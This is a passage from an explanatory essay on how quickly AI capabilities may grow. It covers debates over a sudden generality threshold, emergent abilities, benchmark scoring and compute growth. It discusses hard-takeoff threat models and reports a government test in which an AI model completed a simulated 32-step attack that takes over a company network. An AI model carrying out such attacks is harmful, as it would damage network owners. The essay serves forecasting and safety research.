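Ngo made Christiano's argument more specific in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Chimpanzees evolved without a culture that built up over generations, so there was little selection for using intelligence to develop technology. Ngo suggested that culture was so limited before humans mainly because its growth is very sensitive to how faithfully each generation copies the last.

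A simple model shows how sensitive it can be. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *r* of the skills it inherits and invents *k* new ones. The number of skills then settles at

*k*/(1 − *r*)

If each generation invents one new skill and keeps half of the old ones, the group ends up with 2 skills. If each keeps 90%, the group ends up with 10, and at 99% it ends up with 100. In this model, a modest improvement in copying, perhaps from better memory or language, can greatly increase what a group knows even if no individual gets much better at reasoning.

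If this is what happened, Ngo argued, AI developers shouldn't expect a similar gain. Their systems learn from human writing from the start, so no later system will suddenly gain access to culture.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects a related argument from evolution. The argument is that evolution built human brains that gain abilities far faster than evolution could add them, and that training will likewise produce something inside an AI that improves far faster than training can improve it. This comparison is weaker if culture explains the speed of human progress. Evolution could not write what parents had learned into their children's genes, so each generation started almost from nothing until culture let people pass on their knowledge. Training changes an AI's internal settings directly, and developers can copy those settings, so AI mostly doesn't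 face this barrier.

In another published conversation, Yudkowsky answered Ngo that AI may lack the cultural jump but will have other advantages. He argued that developers may be able to run more and more of an AI, whereas people cannot enlarge their brains or join them together. Ngo objected that, at the time, it was hard to improve a trained network by giving it more computing power while it ran. That objection has weakened, since developers now train models that reason at length before answering and often do better with more time.

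Yudkowsky also drew a broader lesson from human history, which turned out to contain a threshold in culture, communication or something else. He thought the history of AI would contain strange thresholds too, and that AI's future looks simple only because nobody knows it yet. This is a good reason not to be certain that AI progress will be smooth. But an unspecified threshold could be any size, including too small to matter.

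Ngo replied that people will fill the gaps in what AI can do. An AI that can handle nine parts of a ten-part job is useful if a person does the tenth, so its impact should grow before it can do everything. Early humans had no other intelligent species to help them, and Ngo thought they would have developed more gradually with such help. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He expected weaker AI to support industries that are "mostly human plus one thing", so he thought AI would have little effect on world output until it could do without people altogether.

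Culture probably explains much of why human technology advanced so quickly, since people's brains have changed little over the few thousand years in which it advanced most. But culture is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn to read or do arithmetic as children do. Some difference between human and chimpanzee brains lets people learn human culture, and it is still unclear whether that difference is a general core or a collection of smaller improvements in language, imitation and memory.

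### Universal but weak

Christiano had another reason to doubt a sudden takeoff at the threshold. He used *universality* for the ability to keep learning on one's own and, given enough time, reach arbitrarily high levels of skill. He argued that if universality is so valuable, developers will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it as early as possible. The first universal AI would then be much weaker than a person and would improve from there, rather than AI resembling a human with a handicap until the day the handicap disappears and everything changes. He suspected that people could already have built universal AI in 2018, but that it would have been too slow to be worth the trouble.

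Yudkowsky called it "very plausibly true" that universality would first appear in a system less sophisticated than a human brain, but he argued that this weak stage need not last long. He said an exciting result could bring the project a hundred times more computing power, and he saw no reason why reaching a dangerous level should then take five more years.

He also doubted that a system with weak general reasoning would be weak overall. When humans first began to think deeply, they could not write code or do exact arithmetic, and no human becomes superhuman at Go within a day of learning the rules. An AI at the same stage of general reasoning might be able to do all three.

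This second point seems right, and it makes any comparison with a "weak human" misleading. The first is less secure because it depends on how much has already been spent. In his notes on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky imagined a board deciding to put $100 million into enlarging a promising AI. A company can easily multiply the budget of a $1 million prototype by a hundred, but a project that already costs $1 billion would need $100 billion and the chips and power stations to match. So heavy spending on the main line of AI research leaves less room for a sudden increase there, though a cheap prototype outside it could still grow very quickly.

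### Breadth without depth

Yudkowsky and his critics argued about two systems available in 2021, GPT-3 and MuZero. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and dozens of Atari video games without being given their rules. Developers train both kinds of system by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's internal numbers in whatever direction lowers its loss.

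Yudkowsky thought that MuZero and GPT-3 had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". In his view, neither was as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee, yet MuZero was better than chimpanzees at many Atari games, and GPT-3 at many problems that can be put as text. He argued that, through gradient descent, they had memorized huge numbers of shallow patterns from far more data than any animal sees. Enough overlapping patterns can handle a wide range of tasks without producing the deeper reasoning that lets people work out something unfamiliar.

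He acknowledged that GPT-3 was a problem for him, because it generalized more, and with a simpler design, than even he had predicted when he argued with Hanson. He also counted it as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, who he thought had come closest to predicting it. But he suspected that adding more layers to such networks would not be enough for a true AGI.

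Ngo asked where the shallow kind of AI would stop improving. He argued that even the least able people have general intelligence, and that their brains work in much the same way as Einstein's. It would be strange, he said, if AI overtook them at scientific reasoning without general intelligence, then stopped in the narrow gap between them and the best scientists. Yudkowsky guessed that it would stop before overtaking even the least able. When Ngo suggested a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence, Yudkowsky said that such a person was far above GPT-3 and, with enough practice, could write more cogently than it about a narrow field of science.

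This prediction was bold but hard to test. Yudkowsky allowed that a later GPT might hold its own in a debate with an economics professor by reusing arguments it had found online, but he would not have counted that as science. He also thought that many published papers contribute nothing to science, so getting papers through peer review would not be a clear test either.

Soares suggested that Yudkowsky was confident there would be no long "half-capable" period between shallow AI and dangerous AI. Yudkowsky replied that his model allowed such a period, though he later added that he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which AI could greatly raise world output and people actually used it to do so. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was wrong to discount this middle period. In his summary in *3rd discussion*, he wrote that Yudkowsky relied on one powerful abstraction, ignored how messy it becomes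 in practice, and so predicted a dramatic jump with little time to learn and prepare.

Since then, language models have spread into programming, advanced mathematics and long tasks on a computer. This happened over several years and many releases, most of which improved several abilities moderately. No single model went from failing at nearly everything to succeeding at nearly everything. This looks much more like gradual improvement than a threshold, and the partly capable systems along the way have been useful enough for people to pay for them.

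But progress has been uneven. Models that could write complicated software still failed at simple puzzles that most people solve without training. Yudkowsky's idea of breadth without depth explains this better than the image of a handicapped human does. The danger for his view is that "shallow" may come to mean whatever AI has already learned to do, in which case no amount of gradual progress could count as evidence against a deep core.

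### ARC-AGI-3 and learning something unfamiliar

A test published in March 2026 comes close to measuring the depth that Yudkowsky thought was missing. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how well AI handles new kinds of problem, described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. The games avoid language and specialist knowledge, so training on most of the internet should help little.

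The score depends on efficiency as well as success. Under the rule published at launch, if a person needs *h* actions for a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²

up to a maximum of 100%. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. If it never finishes, it gets nothing.

| 2026 | Best-scoring model | Score | Actions for each human action, if equally efficient on every level |
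|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 14 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 1.8 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.3 |

ARC Prize reported the later results in *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both from 2026. The last column illustrates the scoring rule rather than estimating what the models did, because a real model may finish some levels and fail others completely.

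The rise from 0.50% to over 60% in less than six months looks like a threshold, but some of it could come from the scoring rule, which squares efficiency. If an AI starts out needing 16 times as many actions as a person and halves that number at regular intervals, its score goes from 0.4% to 1.6%, then to 6%, 25% and 100%. The AI improves steadily, but its score barely moves at first and then rises sharply. In the table, the score rises sixtyfold between March and July while the illustrative efficiency rises about eightfold. Eightfold in four months would still be very fast, so squaring wouldn't explain the whole rise. And if the models mostly either failed a level or solved it as efficiently as a person, squaring made little difference. The overall scores alone don't show which of these happened.

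Very low scores are also sensitive to details. The March version of ARC Prize's paper gave the best score as 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. An April revision gave it as 0.50%, by a different model.

The software around the model mattered even more. A *harness* is the program that connects a model to a test, and it affects what the model can keep track of as it plays. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the one to use for comparing companies. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on another harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working record of the game. The difference, more than a third of the available points, depended on how the system handled a long session. Yudkowsky would expect a modest design change to produce a gain this large sometimes, but this result comes from only one test.

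Developers may also have worked specifically on this kind of problem once ARC Prize had published the test. The scored games are kept private so that a model can't memorize their solutions, but a company could still build thousands of similar games and train on those. We can't tell from the scores how much of this happened.

If AI had crossed a generality threshold in these months, many unrelated abilities should have improved sharply at the same time. That does not seem to have happened, since an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks kept rising at close to its earlier rate. AI probably did get better quickly at learning unfamiliar games, helped by deliberate effort, though the scoring may have made the improvement look larger. This is still evidence against the view that AI of this kind could not learn an unfamiliar environment at all. Either gradient descent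 can produce more depth than Yudkowsky suspected, or people can solve these games without the kind of depth he had in mind.

### What would count against a threshold

A better test would be to train a series of increasingly capable models on some domains and then test them on many others, chosen in advance and absent from the training data. If generality has a threshold, the models should do badly on nearly all the untrained domains and then improve on most of them at about the same point. If generality comes in degrees, they should improve first on the domains most similar to the training data and only later on the rest. The second result, repeated across several generations of models, would be strong evidence against a threshold in AI built this way, but weaker evidence against one in AI with a completely different design.

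A long period of partly capable AI would also count against the threshold argument. Yudkowsky said his model mainly ruled out AI reaching certain levels and then staying there for ten years while the technology spread through the economy. Original science provides an earlier test, because he expected shallow AI to remain worse at it than nearly everyone. If AI makes small but real discoveries in a few fields, then larger ones in more fields, and still fails badly elsewhere, then either science doesn't require the core of general intelligence or AI can acquire that core a little at a time.

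His other example is a much less useful test. He proposed asking an AI to design microscopic machinery that could make two strawberries identical at the cellular level, though not at the molecular level. He thought the first AI able to do this could also end the world, so by the time anyone could check his prediction, it would be too late to learn from the result.

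## Abilities that appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly

Yudkowsky had asked how smooth curves could be evidence that abilities would improve gradually when no one knew how those abilities related to the curves. In 2022, researchers began publishing measurements of how one such curve, a language model's training loss, relates to what the model can do. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved steeply, even though their loss fell smoothly as they grew. Researchers call abilities that appear this way *emergent*.

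These abrupt gains look like small versions of the jump that Yudkowsky expected, but their occurrence alone is not enough to support his view. A scoring method can make steady progress look sudden. When progress really is sudden, people may still be able to predict it from smaller models. And even an unpredicted jump on one task may make a new model only slightly more useful than the one before it, whereas a hard takeoff requires a system far stronger than its predecessors.

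### When every step has to be right

The scaling law for loss also has a version based on a model's size. Without the floor, it is the power law

*L*(*N*) = (*c*/*N*)^α

where *N* is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and *c* and α are positive constants.

Take a task made up of separate steps, such as the digits of a sum, and suppose the loss on each step follows this curve. With natural logarithms, the loss on a step is −ln *p*, where *p* is the model's chance of getting that step right, so *p* = *e*^(−*L*). If the task has *n* steps and a single mistake spoils it, the chance of success is

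*p*^*n* = *e*^(−*n*·*L*(*N*))

For a task of 32 steps, this gives the following results.

| Chance of getting one step right | Loss per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 32 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 6.4 | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 3.2 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.6 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 72% |

The model makes half as many mistakes in the second row as in the first, but its score on a test that counts only flawless answers barely changes. From the second row to the fourth, its accuracy on each step rises by eight percentage points, and it goes from almost always failing to succeeding about half the time.

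The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but real steps are often neither. If mistakes tend to come together, because the model either understands a problem or doesn't, it will produce flawless answers more often than the formula predicts. The same is true if it can notice and correct its mistakes. And if one step is much harder than the others, success on the whole task depends mostly on that step.

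On the usual charts, which show model size on a logarithmic scale, the success rate on a longer task stays near zero until models are larger, but then rises along a curve of the same shape. Going from 3% to 72% requires cutting the loss per step roughly tenfold, however many steps the task has. If a model ten times larger has half the loss per step, that rise requires a model more than two thousand times larger. So if performance rises this much over a much narrower range of sizes, models must also be improving unusually fast at the individual steps.

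### The jumps reported in 2022

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives three examples from published results. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, but accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. DeepMind's model Gopher was tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects and on which guessing scores 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Google's program-writing models barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, and then the share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when their size doubled.

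Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared this with the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than the average for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of what a language model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly without affecting the average loss much. Suppose a skill matters for one word in 100,000, and the model's probability for the right word there rises from 0.01 to 0.99. The loss on that word falls by about 4.6, but the average loss falls by less than 0.00005, too little to notice on a chart.

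All-or-nothing scoring helps explain why the small models looked hopeless at addition, but GPT-3 must also have improved at addition much faster than at predicting text in general. If errors in the digits are independent, raising accuracy from 8% to 80% requires the loss per digit to fall by a factor of about 11, however many digits there are. The larger model took about 13 times as much computing power to train. With the exponent of 0.05 from the earlier example, that increase lowers general loss by only about 12%.

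In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which became the usual definition. They collected dozens of examples, many of them from BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tests. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored near zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³.

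The threshold depended on how developers built a model as well as on its size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored close to chance, but a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's later model PaLM scored above it. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

Some methods also worked only in large models. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers to math problems only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but helped a model with 68 billion. Another group soon got the same benefit in a model with 11 billion. A technique may therefore seem useless at first and become valuable later, because models grow or because somebody finds a better way to apply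 it.

When a model failed a task, researchers also found it hard to tell whether a larger model of the same general type would succeed. The Word in Context test requires a model to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. But PaLM later did better than chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change to either.

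Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring was part of the explanation. They checked six of the BIG-Bench tasks and found that the models' loss on the correct answers fell even while their scores stayed flat. But they thought a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because many occurred on tasks where the model only has to choose from a list.

### Whether the scoring produced the jumps

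Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring could explain the multiple-choice cases too. A multiple-choice test gives a point if the model assigns more probability to the right option than to any other. With two options, a rise in the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. For exact answers, they derived the *p*^*n* formula above. They acknowledged that its assumption of independence is false, but found that its curves resembled the published ones.

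They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Performance on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size when they counted only flawless answers, but improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by edit distance, roughly the number of wrong symbols. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer.

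Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at where other researchers had reported emergence. BIG-Bench has 39 preferred scoring methods, and more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two of them, exact match and multiple choice. How much this proves depends on how many tasks use those two methods. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. They then produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any, by choosing a suitable scoring method.

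This is good evidence that many of the reported jumps came from applying strict scoring to steady improvement. Forecasters can learn more from smooth scores, but people who want to use a model, or are worried about what it can do, usually care about whether it succeeds. If the answer to a sum is 4,312 and a model gives 9,312, it has three of the four digits right, but its answer is useless to anyone who needs the total. The experiment also had no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so it could not show how performance changes within that 26-fold range.

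Stanford HAI, the AI institute at the researchers' university, suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about larger models unexpectedly gaining abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the paper had not fully ruled out emergence. Their caution was justified, because later researchers still found some of the jumps when they used continuous scores of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues recommended.

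### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of text they were trained on. On eight of the sets, performance improved smoothly from the beginning. On the other four, two exams and two sets of math problems, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

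For the two exams, Du and colleagues also looked at the probability the models gave to the correct option. This score is continuous, but it too stayed flat and then began to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score had been improving before that, but they pointed out that this doesn't always mean a model is getting better at the task. If a model knows nothing about a four-option question and picks an answer at random with full confidence, its average Brier score is 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to give each option a probability of 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, although it still knows nothing about the answer.

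This threshold was real for these models, and performance on all four tests began to improve there, which is a little like the generality threshold discussed earlier. But performance then rose gradually as loss continued to fall, rather than jumping. The figure of 2.2 has no special meaning for other models, since it depends on their training text and how developers divide it into pieces.

Some of the jump in exam scores may come from a fairly trivial skill, answering in the required format. To do well on MMLU, a model must both know the subject and answer in multiple-choice format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the abrupt rise in scores to learning the format. A model may therefore know many of the answers for some time before it can give them in that format.

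Zhao and colleagues also noticed that researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. Before training, a program sets a model's parameters to random values, which depend on a number called the *seed*. The researchers trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that failed almost completely. The share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size.

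This can produce a jump when a company trains only one model of each size. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. The company may well see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the skill appears at the third size. With different random seeds, the skill might have appeared at the second or the fourth.

The two groups remained when the researchers scored each model by its loss on the worst digit in an answer, so strict scoring had not created them. There was also a true minimum size for the ability. No single-layer model could add the longer numbers, however wide it was, and successful models appeared quite suddenly at three layers. But most three-layer models still failed, so a typical single run would seem to gain the ability only at a size above the minimum.

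They found a similar pattern in a real language model with 500 million parameters. They randomly reset part of it 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of exam questions and news. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they couldn't follow the format. At 10%, one group stayed close to zero and another scored at least 25%, which is what guessing would give. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored roughly 25% or better. A model three times as large consistently reached that level when exam questions made up only 10% of the mixture.

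These experiments weaken both of the original positions. Emergence isn't only a matter of measurement, because the difference between a model that has learned a skill and one that hasn't can be large under any reasonable score. But the odds of learning the skill can change gradually with model size, so a sudden improvement between two models doesn't show that the larger size was necessary. The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat many times, so their developers can't easily find out how likely their results were.

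### Grokking and sudden learning during training

Abilities can also appear suddenly while a single model is training. The best-known case is *grokking*, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found in small networks learning simple mathematical operations. Long after a network had memorized its training examples, further training could raise its performance on new ones from chance to perfect.

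In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that groks modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. They found that the trained network turned each addition into a rotation around a circle. Understanding this method let them measure how much of it was present at any time. The network first memorized its examples, then gradually built the general method alongside what it had memorized, and finally removed the memorized part. The sudden success on new problems came late in this process.

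Grokking is a real change in what a network can do with problems it hasn't seen, even though the mechanism behind it grew gradually. Ordinary measurements missed that growth because performance was already perfect on the training problems and still at chance on new ones. However, Nanda and colleagues found their gradual measures by studying a network that had already learned the method. To use this approach as a warning, researchers would need to know what mechanism to look for before the ability appeared.

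A smooth loss curve may consist largely of sudden changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separated a model's loss by individual example and by the direction in which its parameters were moving. They found many abrupt improvements that the average had concealed. For instance, when a model was learning to add three-digit numbers, their method identified the moment the model learned to carry a digit, which they could not find by grouping the ordinary loss curves.

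If a model learns ten thousand skills at different times, each instantly and each accounting for one ten-thousandth of the total fall in loss, its loss curve will look smooth. Even if a hundred of the skills arrive at once, that drop is only 1% of the total fall. This supports the modest reply to gradualism, because many small jumps would produce a smooth curve. It gives no reason to expect one enormous jump, which would require thousands of skills to arrive together, or a single skill to matter far more than its share of the fall in loss.

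*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified a cause for some of these jumps. Language models use a mechanism called *attention* to choose which earlier words to draw on when predicting the next one. The researchers studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size and copies saved throughout training. In one test, a model saw the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9.

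The probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. The timing of the jump varied by seed, and some of the smaller models never made it. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, and larger models usually learned it sooner. The jump coincided with changes in attention, such as attending to the previous appearance of the same number. When the researchers put the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy could do most of what the later one could, so it had lacked little else.

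In a simplified task, steering a model's attention to the right places let it learn smoothly and almost at once. A better design could therefore remove a bottleneck that delays many abilities, though Baherwani and colleagues had only limited evidence for this. One alternative design learned the right pattern far more efficiently than a standard model, but only on a single artificial task. The language models were all tiny by current standards, and the abilities were simple ones such as continuing a pattern.

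*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found that several continuous measures of a small model, including its vocabulary and the length of its words, changed abruptly together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

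### Seeing an ability coming

A real jump may still be predictable. If success requires many correct steps, the simplest method is to measure accuracy on each step. Researchers can also use a test with more questions. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will probably fail every question on a test of 100, but it will succeed about ten times on a test of 10,000. Researchers can then follow the success rate from 0.1% to 1% and 10%, while a smaller test would show nothing until quite late. Neither method helps much if the model still performs at chance on every part of the task.

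Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, proposed a method for this harder case. *Fine-tuning* means giving a trained model some additional training on a particular task. They described performance with the formula

performance = *B* + *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0)

where *L* is the model's loss during its general training, *B* is its performance at chance, *E* is the loss at which it begins to improve, and *A* is how quickly it then improves. If *E* is 2.2, performance stays at *B* until the loss falls below 2.2.

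Fine-tuning makes a model succeed at a higher loss, so a weaker model can show an ability that would otherwise appear only in a stronger one. The more examples it gets, the earlier the ability appears. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on different numbers of examples, measured how *E* moved, and fitted the curve

*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^*a* + *C*

where *D* is the number of examples and *k*, *a* and *C* are constants. They then followed the curve back to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains, and so estimated when a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

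They tried this on four tests where they already knew the loss at which the ability appeared, and their best estimate was within 0.1 of it each time. In some cases, they could make the prediction from models trained with a quarter of the computing power that the ability required. That is useful but not very far ahead, since the two GPT-3 models that got 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right differed more than thirteenfold in computing power.

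The method also requires choosing the task in advance and finding examples of it. Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out that people can give a language model almost any request, so whole areas of ability may go unnoticed until somebody happens to try them. Developers can now look for early signs of a danger they have thought of, such as help with a cyberattack, but they are much less likely to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

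### A simulated attack with 32 steps

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how these issues arise with a recent and potentially dangerous ability. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's computer network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

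Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The share of attempts that completed the attack therefore rose from zero to 30% with one new model, while the average number of steps completed rose by a little over a third.

The *p*^*n* formula gives a rough idea of how much each model had to improve. Suppose every step has the same chance of success and an attempt ends at the first step the model can't get past. The average number of completed steps is then

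*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³²

An average of 16 requires a *p* of about 0.953, and an average of 22 requires about 0.976. Halving the chance of getting stuck at each step, from 4.7% to 2.4%, would therefore be enough to raise the average from 16 to 22. On the same assumptions, Opus 4.6 should have finished about 22% of the time and Mythos Preview about 46%. Both did worse, perhaps because some of the later steps are harder, although with only ten attempts each, luck could have affected the results a lot.

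The change matters to a network's owner because a completed attack does more harm than an unfinished one, but it could happen without any sudden change inside the model. The step counts made it fairly predictable that some model would finish the attack before long, though the timing was harder to predict. CyberScoop reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both improved faster than any of the trends AISI had measured in its cyber tests.

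The budget for each attempt also affects the result. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses data from the test to study token use, and gives credit for reaching each of nine milestones. A new model can therefore appear to cross a threshold at one budget when an older model might have crossed it at a larger one.

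Failed attempts may also do an attacker little harm. With a 3% chance of success each time, ten independent attempts give a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, and with a 30% chance they give 97%. AISI's simulation had no active defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model. On a well-defended network, one alarm might end the attack and prevent another attempt, so reliability at every step would matter much more. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against such a network.

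Competitors were not far behind on this test. By May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, GPT-5.5 had also finished in three of ten attempts. AISI had by then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The first version had failed that test. According to Epoch AI, an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber abilities, while the version Anthropic gave to selected organizations was much stronger.

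So a model can gain a sizable lead in one field, even between two versions with the same name, but this is still far from the lead a hard takeoff requires. Even on this test, the weaker models could be used for harm before any model finished, since an attacker with some skill could have a model do the 16 or 22 steps it can manage and do the rest himself.

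## Smooth growth that is too fast to respond to

AI could improve at a perfectly regular rate and still leave people too little time to respond, because a legislature takes about as long to pass a law however capable AI systems are. This argument is compatible with the gradualists' claims that progress is smooth and that weaker systems come first. It depends on how many months pass between the warning and the danger.

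*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares smooth but very fast progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimeter away, but nobody would want to ski down it. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in the first item of MIRI's edition of his list of reasons to expect disaster. He thinks that events will not, by default, happen slowly enough to make reacting easy.

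If a quantity doubles every *d* months, a delay of *T* months multiplies it by

2^(*T*/*d*)

Plotted on a logarithmic scale against calendar time, this growth is a straight line. The line never bends upward, so the chart never starts to look alarming. Yet each doubling adds more than all the growth before it. Going from 1 to 8 adds 7, and the next doubling, from 8 to 16, adds 8.

Something that doubles every four months will double six times during a two-year delay, growing 64-fold. Delays of this length are normal. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most powerful models, in June 2025, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). At the same doubling rate, a quantity grows more than twentyfold in those 18 months.

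### How the growth rates multiply

Three things determine how much computing effectively goes into a model: what the developer spends on training, how much computation a dollar buys, and how much a given amount of computation achieves with the best known methods. If *S*, *H* and *A* stand for these,

effective computing power = *S* × *H* × *A*

so their growth rates multiply. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It also estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. If chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, effective computing power grows by

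2.4 × 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 9.4

times a year, or almost 90-fold in two years. These figures are rough. When Epoch AI estimated the growth of training computation directly, it got four to five times a year, not the 3.4 that the first two numbers give, and this would raise the product to about 13. The estimate for better methods is the least certain, with a range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

Spending was still growing quickly in 2026. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, 77% more than in 2025, though this covers much more than training runs. Four more years at that rate would take the total past $7 trillion a year, more than the current annual output of any country except the United States and China, so growth in spending will probably have to slow before then. If spending stopped growing, the other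 two factors would together still give growth of 3.9 times a year, provided that researchers could keep finding better methods without ever-larger experiments.

None of this shows what the models can do, so researchers also test them on actual work.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

The most widely cited test of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

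*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose *h* is one hour and *b* is 1. The model then succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

An AI's 80% horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, is much shorter than its 50% horizon. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that unreliability has been the main weakness of this kind of AI. By METR's measure, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of about four hours. The choice of bar affects reaction time less than it seems to, as long as both horizons double at the same rate. A horizon a quarter as long is two doublings behind,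 which is eight months if each doubling takes four months.

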